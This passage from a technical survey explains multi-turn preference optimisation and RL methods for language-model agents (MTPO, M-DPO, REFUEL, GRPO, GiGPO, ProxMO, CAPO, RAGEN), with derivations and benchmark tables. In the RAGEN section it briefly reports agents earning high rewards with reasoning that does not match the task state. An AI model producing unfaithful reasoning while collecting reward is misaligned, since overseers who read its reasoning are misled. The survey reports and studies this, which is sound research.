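$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*_\alpha \,\|\, \pi_t) \;\le\; \frac{32\,H\,\mathbb{Q}^2}{\alpha^2 (t+1)},$$

where $\pi^*_\alpha$ is the equilibrium of the penalised game, $H$ the number of turns and $\mathbb{Q}$ a bound on the size of the Q-values. The proof covers the tabular setting, in which the algorithm stores a separate probability for every reply to every history and knows each Q-value exactly. A neural network shares its parameters across histories and estimates the values from samples, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

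The bound is also loose. With $\alpha = 0.1$, ten turns and $\mathbb{Q} = 1$, it equals $32{,}000/(t+1)$. Another result in the paper shows that the equilibrium is within a divergence of 5 from the reference policy. If training starts from the reference policy, the theorem doesn't improve on that limit until about 6,400 updates.

Wang and colleagues object that the penalised game has a different equilibrium from the one defined by the judges' preferences, and that a larger penalty increases the difference. They solve the penalised game repeatedly, using each solution as the next reference, which leads to the original equilibrium. Their version treats each token of a single reply as a step, so it has no user whose responses are uncertain.

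### The neural version

In practice, the current policy generates two conversations for each prompt. A preference model, trained beforehand on the judge's verdicts, estimates the probability that one beats the other. A critic estimates one value per turn, generalised advantage estimation turns these into advantages $\hat A$, and the policy minimises

$$-\hat A(x,y)\,\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) + \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \mu)[x].$$

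The implementation leaves out the term that keeps each policy near the previous one. Shani and colleagues expect the term that keeps each policy near the reference policy to provide enough stability.

Kumar and colleagues classify MTPO as value-based. This fits the tabular algorithm, where the Q-values directly determine the next policy, but the neural version is a policy-gradient method with a critic. This version resembles Turn-PPO with a judge in place of the reward.

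### Education Dialogue

To test MTPO without a numerical reward, Shani and colleagues had Google's Gemini Ultra write conversations between a teacher and a student on topics from photosynthesis to the Taj Mahal. Each student had a preferred way of learning, which the teacher didn't know in advance, and some became anxious or rude when taught differently. The researchers then trained one small T5 model on the conversations to play the teacher and another to play the student. Gemini also acted as the judge, with instructions that named qualities such as clear, enthusiastic explanations and active participation.

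They compared MTPO with imitation of the conversations, single-turn RLHF and multi-turn RLHF. In single-turn RLHF, the judge predicted which of two replies would lead to a better lesson. Multi-turn RLHF fits a Bradley–Terry reward to whole conversations. The table shows how often Gemini preferred conversations from MTPO-τ, a variant that generates conversations with a mixture of the current and reference policies.

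| Opponent | 770-million-parameter models | 3-billion-parameter models |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 91.4% | 95.9% |
| Single-turn RLHF | 72.3% | 95.1% |
| Multi-turn RLHF | 71.2% | 86.1% |

With the smaller models, multi-turn RLHF beat single-turn RLHF in only 54.8% of comparisons, but with the larger ones it won 82%. Judging whole conversations therefore helped much more at the larger size, while replacing the reward with direct preferences helped at both sizes.

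Aiming for a Nash equilibrium did not help when the labels were poor. In a separate test with a smaller judge, ordinary RLHF beat a Nash method in 63% of comparisons when both used single-turn labels. Shani and colleagues suggest that the Nash method found the equilibrium of an inaccurate preference model, while RLHF stayed closer to the reference policy.

Another baseline continued the conversation from each reply to the end before the judge compared the two. This did no better than asking the judge to predict the outcome, probably because the resulting labels, like returns from old conversations, become outdated as the policy changes.

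Gemini generated the original conversations, supplied the training preferences and judged the results, so the win rates measure how well the teacher matched Gemini's preferences. No people rated the lessons, and the evaluation did not measure whether a student had learned more. The judge's instructions included criteria other than whether the student understood the topic.

### Car Dealer

The researchers also used the Car Dealer task from LMRL-Gym, where the reward is the sale price. A policy-gradient method trained on the price scored 58.4. MTPO scored 57.1 with preferences calculated from the prices, and 58.6 with a preference model trained on a fixed set of comparisons. Multi-turn RLHF scored 53.2 with the same kind of data. The margins of error were 0.2 to 0.3.

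Training on preferences alone therefore matched training on explicit rewards. The researchers generated these preferences from the prices with the Bradley–Terry formula, so a single scale could represent them exactly and a Nash equilibrium had no theoretical advantage. They suggest that MTPO beat multi-turn RLHF because a preference model may generalise better than a reward model.

### Direct preference learning with a code interpreter

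MTPO needs a preference model, a critic and new conversations throughout training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is simpler because it trains the policy on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, without a reward model or a critic. This is possible because, with a KL penalty, the reward can be calculated, up to a constant, from the ratio of the best policy's probabilities to the reference model's.

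Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, extended DPO to models that solve mathematics problems by writing Python code and reading its output over up to six turns. Their multi-turn loss (M-DPO) for a successful trajectory $w$ and a failed one $l$ is

$$L = -\log \sigma\Bigl(\beta \sum_{h} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a^w_h \mid s^w_h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^w_h \mid s^w_h)} - \beta \sum_{h} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a^l_h \mid s^l_h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^l_h \mid s^l_h)}\Bigr).$$

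The paper prints the two sums in the opposite order, presumably by mistake, since that order would favour the failed trajectory. The sums include only tokens that the model wrote. Ordinary DPO applied to the whole record would also train the model to predict the interpreter's messages.

This loss is correct only if the history determines the environment's response. Otherwise, the derivation leaves an extra term at each turn, $V(s_{h+1}) - \mathbb{E}[V(s_{h+1})]$, which measures the luck in that response. If half of all users respond helpfully to a question, giving a state worth 0.9, and half respond vaguely, giving one worth 0.5, the term is +0.2 or −0.2. M-DPO ignores this term, so it credits the model's replies for the user's helpfulness. Code usually gives the same output every time, so the term vanishes. For dialogue, Xiong and colleagues say that estimating the term would require a value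 network, which removes much of DPO's simplicity.

In each of three rounds, the model attempted each problem 30 times, and the researchers paired a correct attempt with an incorrect one. The table shows Gemma-1.1-7B's percentage accuracy on school word problems (GSM8K) and competition problems (MATH).

| Method | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 77.5 | 46.1 |
| Filtered imitation | 79.2 | 47.3 |
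| DPO on the whole record | 81.7 | 48.9 |
| M-DPO, fixed reference model | 79.9 | 48.0 |
| M-DPO, reference updated each round | 83.9 | 51.2 |

Leaving out the interpreter's messages added a little over two points on each test. Updating the reference model added 4.0 points on GSM8K and 3.2 on MATH. Xiong and colleagues suspect that the model can safely move further from the original here because checking the final answer gives a more accurate reward than a model of human preferences.

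The gains disappeared when each model could make more than 16 attempts at a problem and needed only one success. Training had made correct solutions more likely without extending the range of problems the model could solve. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that agents trained with multi-turn reinforcement learning instead stayed ahead of their base model as the number of attempts grew. The training methods and tasks differ, so the difference in results can't be attributed to the number of turns alone.

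### Regressing relative returns

REFUEL, which compares two simulated continuations of the same history, handles unpredictable users without a critic. Its loss for replies $y$ and $y'$ with final rewards $r$ and $r'$ is

$$L = \Bigl(\frac{1}{\eta}\Bigl[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid s)}{\pi_t(y \mid s)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y' \mid s)}{\pi_t(y' \mid s)}\Bigr] - (r - r')\Bigr)^2.$$

The final rewards depend on luck, but a squared-error fit averages out the luck and converges on the difference in Q-values. In the football example that difference is 0.3, so with $\eta = 5$, a policy that asks half the time would ask 82% of the time after one exact update. Unlike MTPO, the method requires a numerical reward for each conversation.

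*Regressing the Relative Future* also addresses covariate shift, which arises because a policy trained on recorded histories doesn't practise continuing from its own earlier replies, as it must in use. The researchers trained four versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 with the same kind of regression loss, using a 70-billion-parameter model as the user. They varied where the histories came from and which turns they trained. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each version's output to the untrained model's.

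| Source of histories | Turns trained | Win rate at turn 1 | Win rate at turn 5 | Average over five turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded dialogues | Last only | 60.0% | 48.4% | 51.5% |
| Recorded dialogues | Any | 58.3% | 54.6% | 54.2% |
| Current policy | Last only | 55.2% | 57.8% | 54.2% |
| Current policy (REFUEL) | Any | 55.2% | 58.6% | 56.6% |

Each change adds about 2.5 points to the average, and both help mainly in later turns. The small model also beat Llama 3.1 70B at turn 5, by 58.6% to 55.4%, though the larger model had the higher average, 61.2%. Each win rate comes from 500 dialogues and has a standard error of about two points, so the lead at turn 5 is weak evidence. The researchers did not compare the method with PPO or MTPO because a value network would have needed too much memory.

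### Smaller comparisons and several judges

Later work has mostly tried to make comparisons more precise. *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (DMPO, 2024) adds weights to the multi-turn DPO loss so that early turns count more. With a discount of 0.9 and five turns, the last turn has 16% of the first turn's weight. *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026) applies this loss to agents that work at the command line.

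Ma, Kong and colleagues (2025) argue in *SDPO* that comparing whole sessions is too coarse. Every good turn in a losing session counts as bad, and a session may win because the partner behaved differently. They use GPT-4o to find the turn where a conversation went wrong, then generate five continuations from that point and compare a short segment of the best one with a segment of equal length from the original.

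On SOTOPIA, a set of role-played social situations, Ma and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model scored 8.56 out of 10 for achieving its goals when talking to a copy of itself, compared with 8.28 for DMPO and 7.95 for single-turn DPO. With GPT-4o as the partner, the scores were closer: 8.13, 8.00 and 7.80. They present their loss as more rigorous because equal lengths cancel a constant in the derivation. But the derivation also assumes that the policy can produce any distribution of situations, which is not possible with an unpredictable partner, so the problem of luck that Xiong and colleagues identified remains.

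At every turn, *Preference Tree Optimization* (2026) simulates the next few turns for each of several candidate replies, then compares the replies. This assigns credit more precisely than one verdict per conversation, but it requires many more simulated turns.

*Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games* (Wu, Viano and colleagues, 2025) builds more directly on MTPO. Their judge compares two conversations after every turn, and the policy maximises the sum of its win rates. They prove that their method comes within $\epsilon$ of the equilibrium after a number of updates proportional to $1/\epsilon$, compared with $1/\epsilon^2$ for earlier methods, which they say include MTPO. Judging every turn makes it easier to locate mistakes, but it can bring back the bias that MTPO was designed to avoid. A judge who dislikes the question about football after the first turn will count it as a loss, which later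 wins have to make up for.

Other researchers have kept several standards of quality separate. *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (2025) extends the two-player game to many players, which can represent different groups of raters or earlier versions of the model. *Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2026) trains both a coach and a simulated client with DPO, using a pair of replies only if one is at least as good as the other on every measure and better on at least one. This avoids having to weight the measures, but it discards pairs where they conflict, so the coach gets no training on those trade-offs.

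## Policy gradients over whole interactions: GRPO and its turn-level variants

MTPO, like PPO and ArCHer, trains a critic to estimate how well a conversation is going. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) instead compares several attempts at the same task. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO for single replies to mathematics problems, and developers now also use it to train agents that act over many turns.

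### The group as a baseline

A PPO critic is typically about as large as the policy, and it has to estimate a value at every token even though the reward usually arrives only at the last one. GRPO uses an average instead. For each task, the policy produces $G$ trajectories with returns $R_1, \dots, R_G$, and the advantage of trajectory $i$ is

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}.$$

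Every token that the model wrote in that trajectory receives this same number. Training then maximises

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|\tau_i|}\sum_{t} m_{i,t}\,\min\bigl(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_i\bigr)\Bigr] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $\rho_{i,t}$ is the new policy's probability for token $t$ divided by the old policy's. The mask $m_{i,t}$ is 1 for tokens that the model wrote and 0 for text from the user, tool or environment, and $|\tau_i|$ is the number of tokens the model wrote. Clipping works as in PPO, and $\epsilon$ sets how far the ratio can move from 1 before it is clipped.

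The mask is the main addition for multi-turn training. It serves the same purpose as leaving the interpreter's messages out of the M-DPO loss.

Dividing by $|\tau_i|$ also makes training discourage long failures less than short ones, because a failed attempt with ten times as many tokens receives a tenth of the penalty per token.

### Credit for useless turns

Suppose an agent has to buy a particular grey shirt on WebShop. Four attempts earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. In the first attempt, the agent searched, opened the wrong product, went back, opened the right one and bought it. GRPO reinforces the wrong click as strongly as the right one.

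Much of this error averages out over many attempts. If the wrong click is equally common in successes and failures, its +1 and −1 pushes cancel, while the right click mostly receives +1. Equal credit therefore mainly adds noise, which developers can reduce with more samples. But a click that wastes a turn without affecting the result also receives an average push of about zero, so training doesn't discourage it.

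The noise gets worse as trajectories get longer. According to Zhang, a solution to a school mathematics problem takes 200 to 800 tokens and a competition problem can take more than 30,000, all in one turn. WebShop tasks take 5 to 20 turns. Software-engineering tasks take from 20 to over 100 turns and 100,000 to 500,000 tokens or more, and tasks operating a whole computer can reach a million tokens.

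Scoring intermediate steps can reduce the noise. *DeepSeekMath* already included a version of GRPO in which a separate model scored each reasoning step, and a token's advantage was the sum of the normalised scores from its step onwards. Scoring steps is harder for agents. A program or another model can often check a line of algebra, but the value of a search query depends on what it returns.

Zhang also proves that a log of text, actions and rewards may not be enough to tell even whether an action helped or hurt. For example, suppose that support staff use a backup tool when the main server is down, which is half the time, and the main tool otherwise. Every case succeeds, and the log doesn't record the server's status. Two explanations fit this log equally well. In the first, the backup always works and the main tool fails whenever the server is down, so an agent that can't see the server's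 status would succeed 50 percentage points more often with the backup. In the second, the main tool always works and the backup works only when the server is down, so the same agent would succeed 50 points less often with the backup.

The proof depends on actions chosen using information missing from the text. When a language model samples its own actions, they depend only on the text and chance, so averaging over enough fresh attempts still assigns credit correctly. The result is more of a problem for training on old logs, and for methods that ask a language model to read a finished trajectory and decide which turn mattered.

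### Comparing actions from the same state: GiGPO

Trying several clicks from the same search results page could show which click mattered, but returning to that page each time requires many extra interactions. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, observe that agents attempting the same task often reach the same state anyway, partly because they return to earlier states. Their method, GiGPO, collects trajectories as GRPO does, then finds repeated states and compares the actions the agent took from each one.

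For each action, GiGPO computes the discounted return from that turn onwards, $R_t$. It subtracts the average return of all actions from the same state and, in one version, divides by their standard deviation. This gives a step advantage $A^S$, which GiGPO adds to the trajectory's GRPO advantage $A^E$:

$$A(a_t) = A^E(\tau) + \omega\, A^S(a_t).$$

The researchers set $\omega = 1$ without tuning it. The policy update uses the same clipped objective as GRPO.

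In the shirt example, which follows an illustration in their paper, suppose that the first and third attempts reached the same results page. The first attempt visited it twice, before and after opening the wrong product. The third clicked through to the next page and never found the shirt. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the three actions compare as follows:

| Action on the results page | Discounted return | $A^S$ | GRPO advantage | GiGPO advantage |
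|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the wrong product (attempt 1) | 0.86 | +0.60 | +1 | +1.60 |
| Open the right product (attempt 1) | 0.95 | +0.81 | +1 | +1.81 |
| Go to the next page (attempt 3) | 0 | −1.41 | −1 | −2.41 |

GiGPO now ranks the right click slightly above the wrong one, because the agent recovered and lost only two turns. This small gap is reasonable if the agent usually recovers. The decision to go back from the wrong product's page gets just +1, because no other attempt visited that page, so there is nothing to compare it with.

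Feng and colleagues trained two sizes of the open model Qwen2.5 with eight attempts per task. The table shows success rates in per cent, averaged over three training runs.

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | WebShop, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a critic | 54.4 | 51.5 | 80.4 | 68.7 |
| GRPO | 72.8 | 56.8 | 77.6 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO, divided by standard deviation | 86.7 | 65.0 | 90.8 | 72.8 |
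| GiGPO, not divided | 86.1 | 67.4 | 90.2 | 75.2 |

GiGPO's lead over GRPO on ALFWorld is 12 to 14 points, well beyond the variation between runs. Removing either the trajectory advantage or the step advantage lowered success substantially. The extra calculations took 0.54 seconds in an iteration of about 363 seconds. (The paper puts this at under 0.002% of the time, but its own timings give about 0.15%.)

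The version that doesn't divide by the standard deviation did better on WebShop and on the harder ALFWorld tasks. Dividing magnifies results from lopsided groups. If seven of eight attempts succeed, the one failure gets an advantage of −2.65, even if it was bad luck.

More than 65% of the step groups in ALFWorld contained at least two actions. Early in training, over a fifth contained ten or more, mostly because the agent kept repeating invalid actions or walking in loops. By iteration 140, most groups contained six to eight actions because all eight attempts followed much the same route.

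ALFWorld and WebShop suit this method because they have a limited number of rooms and pages. GiGPO matches only the environment's current state, so it groups two agents on the same page even though they may have learned different things earlier. In a conversation, two users will rarely write exactly the same message after the opening. Without repeated states, $A^S$ is zero and GiGPO becomes GRPO.

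### Comparing similar states

Even in ALFWorld, many states occur only once. Fang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization*, found that 30–36% of steps had no match during training. Their method, ProxMO, compares each state with similar ones instead of requiring an exact match. It measures similarity by the words that two states share, with more weight on rare words, and turns the similarities into weights:

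$$A^S(a_t^i) = R_t^i - \sum_j w_{ij} R_t^j, \qquad w_{ij} \propto e^{\text{sim}(s_t^i,\, s_t^j)/0.1}.$$

The sum includes the trajectory itself, which has a similarity of 1. Another state with a similarity of 0.9 gets 37% as much weight. If all seven other states have a similarity of 0.5, the trajectory supplies about 95% of its own baseline, so its step advantage is close to zero. ProxMO therefore reduces the problem of unmatched states but doesn't remove it.

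ProxMO also adjusts the trajectory advantage for difficulty, amplifying successes on tasks the agent usually fails and weakening the penalty for failures on tasks it usually solves. With the published settings, however, this changes an advantage by at most 2.3%. Fang and colleagues report that removing the adjustment lowered performance on every type of ALFWorld task, but an adjustment this small is unlikely to explain much of the method's gain. Removing the soft comparison lowered performance more.

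| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | WebShop, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 70.3 | 52.2 | 79.8 | 67.2 |
| GiGPO | 85.2 | 62.3 | 89.5 | 74.8 |
| ProxMO | 90.6 | 67.1 | 94.5 | 76.5 |

These are success rates in per cent from Fang and colleagues' own runs, which roughly reproduce the earlier results for GRPO and GiGPO. ProxMO scores about five points higher than GiGPO in three of the four columns and 1.7 points higher in the last. Training with ProxMO took 1.09% longer than with GRPO.

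### How much a turn's probability may change

GiGPO and ProxMO change the advantage. Methods also differ in how they measure the policy change that clipping limits. GRPO clips the probability ratio between the new and old policies for each token, while Turn-PPO clips the ratio for a whole reply, which is the product of its tokens' ratios. The exact ratio for a whole trajectory is the product of the ratios for every token the model wrote, because the environment's probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel.

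These products grow quickly with length. If each token becomes 0.1% more likely, a 200-token turn becomes 22% more likely, and a trajectory of ten such turns becomes 7.4 times as likely. GSPO, a sequence-level alternative to GRPO, instead takes the geometric mean of the token ratios, which is 1.001 in both cases. The drawback is that random increases and decreases cancel out over a long reply, so long replies rarely reach the limit.

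Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CAPO*, propose a measure between the two. Let $z_j$ be the logarithm of the ratio for token $j$ in a turn of $L$ tokens, and $\hat\mu$ the average of these logarithms over the whole batch. The turn's ratio is

$$w = \exp\Bigl(\hat\mu + \frac{1}{\sqrt{L}}\sum_{j=1}^{L}(z_j - \hat\mu)\Bigr).$$

If the token changes are independent with standard deviation $\sigma$, their sum has standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{L}$. Dividing the sum by $\sqrt{L}$ makes the spread the same for short and long turns. The table shows the typical spread under this assumption and the results of training a 4-billion-parameter model with each ratio.

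| Ratio | Spread at 20 tokens | Spread at 200 tokens | ALFWorld success (%) | WebShop score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token by token | σ | σ | 84.3 | 73.8 |
| Product over the turn | 4.5σ | 14.1σ | 74.3 | 68.7 |
| Geometric mean over the turn | 0.22σ | 0.07σ | 89.3 | 75.1 |
| Square root of length | σ | σ | 90.7 | 76.2 |
| Square root, centred on the batch average | σ | σ | 92.9 | 78.1 |

The product did worst, even though it is the only turn-level measure that gives the true change in the turn's probability. Part of the difference may come from the clipping limit, since a limit that suits one measure can be far too tight or too loose for another. CAPO used an $\epsilon$ of 0.001, and raising it to 0.1 cut its ALFWorld success to 83.6%.

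Unlike GiGPO and ProxMO, CAPO uses a turn-level critic like the one in Turn-PPO. With a discount factor of 0.95, turn-level GAE scored 10.4 points higher than token-level GAE in CAPO's WebShop tests. Without discounting, it scored only 1.1 points higher, so much of its lead came from not discounting the reward at every token.

With the 4-billion-parameter model, CAPO succeeded in 86.6% of unseen ALFWorld tasks, compared with 79.1% for GiGPO and 74.6% for GRPO. On WebShop, the success rates were 58.2%, 50.0% and 44.2%. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, however, GiGPO reached only 69.4% on unseen ALFWorld tasks, compared with 75.4% for GRPO, so GiGPO's large lead in the original experiments may depend on the model and the set-up.

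### When training collapses

Group comparisons also stop working if the attempts become too similar. When all attempts at a task earn the same reward, every advantage is zero, so the group provides no information about how to improve.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*, studied how training breaks down on Sokoban, WebShop, Bandit and Frozen Lake. In Bandit, the agent chooses once between two options with uncertain payoffs, and in Frozen Lake, it must cross slippery ice. They used a 3-billion-parameter model for WebShop and 0.5-billion-parameter models for the rest.

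On Bandit and Sokoban, both GRPO and PPO improved at first and then collapsed. On Bandit, the model reasoned about the options in varied ways early in training but later repeated the same phrases. The researchers call this the "echo trap". The model learns from its own output, so a phrase that happened to earn a reward becomes more common in the next batch and gets reinforced again.

The standard deviation of rewards often fell before the average did. With PPO on Frozen Lake, it dropped sharply at step 40, while the average held up until step 90. Sudden jumps in gradient size came later, and recovery was unlikely after them. On Sokoban, the standard deviation and the average fell together near step 10, so there was no early warning.

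A critic delayed the collapse on Bandit and Sokoban but did not prevent it. GRPO was more stable on Frozen Lake, probably because random slips make values hard to estimate. Neither method collapsed on WebShop, where the model started with a higher reward.

The researchers tested several remedies:

- **Filtering tasks.** Training used only the tasks whose rewards varied most between attempts. With PPO on Frozen Lake, keeping 75% of the tasks delayed the collapse from step 100 to step 140, and keeping 50% prevented it during the experiment. GRPO benefited less.
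- **Loosening the limits on the policy.** Removing the KL penalty and raising only the upper clipping limit, which lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster, both improved success and kept training stable for longer.
- **Collecting fresh attempts.** Agents learned faster and generalised better when each batch served for one update instead of five or ten.

None of this stopped the model's written reasoning from shrinking. On Sokoban, it fell from 307 tokens per turn to 90 over 200 steps. This may not have hurt performance, since a model trained without written reasoning did about as well on Sokoban and better on a version with new symbols (26.2% against 18.8%). Some trajectories also earned high rewards with reasoning that didn't match the state of the game, which is more worrying for anyone who reads the reasoning to understand an agent.

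Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, describe a form of collapse that entropy, the usual measure of variety, does not detect. A model can word its reasoning differently each time it sees a puzzle and still write much the same things about every puzzle. To detect this, they check which puzzle in the batch makes a given piece of reasoning most probable. This is usually the puzzle it was written for if the reasoning depends on the puzzle, but the match is no better than chance if the reasoning is a template. Across training runs, a related measure correlated with success at +0.39, while the entropy measures correlated with it at between −0.11 and −0.14.

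Their explanation is that tasks with little variation in reward provide little useful signal, while the KL penalty and the bonus for varied output still act with the same strength on every task. Because these two terms don't depend on the task, they gradually reduce the differences between the model's responses to different tasks. The measured gradients fit this explanation, and models trained only on the tasks with the most varied rewards did best.

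Filtering out the tasks whose rewards varied least raised PPO's best success rate on Sokoban from 12.9% to 28.9% with a 3-billion-parameter model. GRPO's average over four tasks rose from 67.5% to 71.2%, though its score on Frozen Lake fell by 3 points. The benefit disappeared when 80% or more of the moves on Frozen Lake were random, because differences in reward then mostly reflected luck. An unpredictable user could cause the same problem in dialogue.

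### Why GRPO spread, and what it costs

GRPO has become so common that most of the credit-assignment methods in Zhang's survey try to improve on its equal credit. It saves memory because it has no critic to store and train. This can also save time, since updating the critic took 101 of the 190 seconds in each iteration of the *CAPO* experiments on WebShop. GRPO needs only a reward for the finished trajectory, which a test suite or an answer checker can supply, and developers can reuse most of their single-turn code.

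GiGPO spread for similar reasons, since it changes only how GRPO calculates advantages. *State2State* (2026) uses GiGPO to check whether an earlier training stage still helps when the algorithm assigns credit more precisely. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) trains models with both GRPO and GiGPO, using eight trajectories per task.

The savings require more samples. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that developers often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than PPO, because an attempt's advantage depends entirely on the others in its group. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 replies per question. Experiments with agents typically use 8 or 16 because each attempt takes much longer. In Zhang's software-engineering example, each attempt uses 131,000 tokens, so a group of eight uses more than a million tokens on one task, and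 a batch of 16 such groups uses about 17 million.

Some of those samples are wasted because every reward in their group is the same. If an agent solves a task half the time, fewer than 1% of groups of eight will have identical rewards. If it solves the task 10% of the time, 43% of groups will, and almost all of those will be complete failures. At 2%, the figure is 85%. Filtering keeps these groups out of the model update, but the agent still has to generate them.

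Larger groups don't always help under a fixed budget, because they leave room for fewer tasks. In the *RAGEN* experiments, a model trained on Sokoban with four attempts per task solved 25.4% of puzzles with new symbols and 21.5% of Frozen Lake tasks. Training with 32 attempts per task gave 20.2% and 18.0%, and training with only one or two gave 12.5% on Frozen Lake.

GRPO also needs to restart a task from the same state. This is easy with a puzzle or a set of programming tests, but whole dialogues require a simulated user, like the one REFUEL uses.

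## Training on conversations invented by a language model

Offline methods such as ILQL train without a simulated user, but they need a log of conversations, which a developer with a new task usually doesn't have. In *Zero-Shot Goal-Directed Dialogue via RL on Imagined Conversations*, Hong and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to invent the log. They reasoned that a language model can imitate how people talk about a task even if it isn't very good at it, and that reinforcement learning can learn a better strategy from the model's mediocre conversations.

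### Users of an unknown type

The invented conversations follow the hidden-parameter MDP, which Doshi-Velez and Konidaris introduced in *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (2013). The user's unseen type $z$ enters both the transitions and the rewards:

$$s' \sim P(\cdot \mid s, a, z), \qquad r = r(s, a, z).$$

For any fixed $z$ this is an ordinary MDP, as *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) points out. But the agent doesn't know which MDP it is in, and each response gives it evidence about $z$. If $b(z)$ is the current probability of type $z$, then after a response $o$ the new probability is proportional to $b(z)\,P(o \mid s,a,z)$. A language model can learn to approximate this update without calculating it explicitly.

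In one of Hong and colleagues' two tasks, a travel agent chooses among 18 activities in six categories, such as food and beach. Suppose a customer would enjoy exactly one activity, and each is equally likely. An immediate recommendation is right 6% of the time. If the agent first asks for the category and gets a truthful answer, its next recommendation is right 33% of the time on average. The question earns no reward itself, but it raises the chance of a correct recommendation by 28 percentage points.

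Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, write the value of a question $a$ after history $h$ as

$$V(a \mid h) = \mathbb{E}_{o}\Bigl[\max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y) \mid h, a, o]\Bigr] - \max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y) \mid h],$$

where $o$ is the user's answer, $y$ the final result and $U$ its usefulness to this user. A question whose answer would not change the result has a value of zero, however much it reveals about the user.

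### The imagination engine

Hong and colleagues call the system that writes the dialogues an imagination engine. It prompts GPT-3.5 in three steps:

1. **Personas.** The model lists types of user who need different treatment. For lessons on reinforcement learning, it proposed four levels of knowledge, from layman to researcher. For travel, it proposed five personalities, such as the indecisive traveller and the luxury seeker, which the researchers combined with preferred activities.
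2. **Dialogues.** The system picks a persona and an outcome, success or failure. The model then writes a whole conversation, both speakers included, that fits them.
3. **Revision.** The model rewrites the conversation so that the user reveals the persona only gradually and ends up as pleased or displeased as the outcome requires.

The third step corrects mistakes. In one example, the prompt called for a travel agent who fails to please a budget-conscious food lover, but GPT-3.5 wrote a conversation in which the customer found an affordable tour and left happy. In the revised version, every tour is too expensive and the customer gives up.

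The researchers generated 50,000 dialogues per task. They already knew the reward for each dialogue because it had been part of the prompt. They trained the much smaller GPT-2 on the dialogues with ILQL, using $\tau = 0.8$ and no conservatism term. Training took less than three days on one GPU.

Training on these invented dialogues can mislead the agent, because GPT-3.5 is given the customer's type and the outcome in advance and the trained agent will have neither. Suppose every invented agent made a recommendation at once, choosing the right activity when the prompt called for success and a random wrong one when it called for failure. If half the prompts called for success, half the dialogues that opened by recommending hiking would succeed. ILQL would then estimate a 50% chance of success for that opening, although it pleases only 6% of customers. Zhang's log of support staff has the same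 problem, because the staff's choices depended on information missing from the text. The prompts for GPT-3.5 reduce the risk by telling the invented agent to ask questions first.

### Tests with twelve people

Twelve people talked to the trained GPT-2 and to GPT-3.5, three times each per task, without knowing which was which. The prompt for GPT-3.5 described the task and explained that it should gather information about the user. The table shows average ratings out of 5.

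| | Lessons, GPT-3.5 | Lessons, trained GPT-2 | Travel, GPT-3.5 | Travel, trained GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accomplished the task | 3.4 | 4.3 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Natural dialogue | 2.3 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| Useful questions | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| Overall satisfaction | 2.4 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 4.1 |

GPT-3.5 also asked questions, but it tended to ask them all at once. It gave one user a numbered survey before explaining behaviour cloning. The trained agent asked a layman whether the term "machine learning" was familiar, then whether they had ever used a computer, and based its explanation on the answer. Part of the difference is therefore style, which a better prompt might have fixed. The ratings also don't measure whether anyone learned more.

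The researchers then had GPT-3.5 play 50 travel customers. The trained agent's first recommendation was right for 44% of them, compared with 18% for GPT-3.5. Within the limit of 15 messages, the success rates were 86% and 82%, a difference of two customers. Hong and colleagues attribute this small gap to the simulated customers stating their preferences too plainly, which let both agents eventually succeed. The trained agent's messages averaged 43 tokens and GPT-3.5's averaged 118. The discount may have encouraged this brevity. At 0.99 per token, a 43-token message reduces the value of everything after it by 35%, and a 118-token message by 70%. The agent may also have learned brevity from the invented dialogues, whose messages were fairly short.

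Imitating the same dialogues might have worked as well, so none of this shows that reinforcement learning was necessary. Hong and colleagues expected the two methods to perform about equally in ordinary conversations and looked for a difference in difficult ones. They chose the difficult cases themselves and wrote three openings per task, playing users who overestimated their own knowledge or disliked the first recommendation. The twelve participants read and rated each agent's continuations.

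| Overall satisfaction | Plain imitation | Filtered imitation | ILQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lessons | 1.8 | 1.6 | 3.7 |
| Travel | 1.9 | 1.5 | 3.4 |

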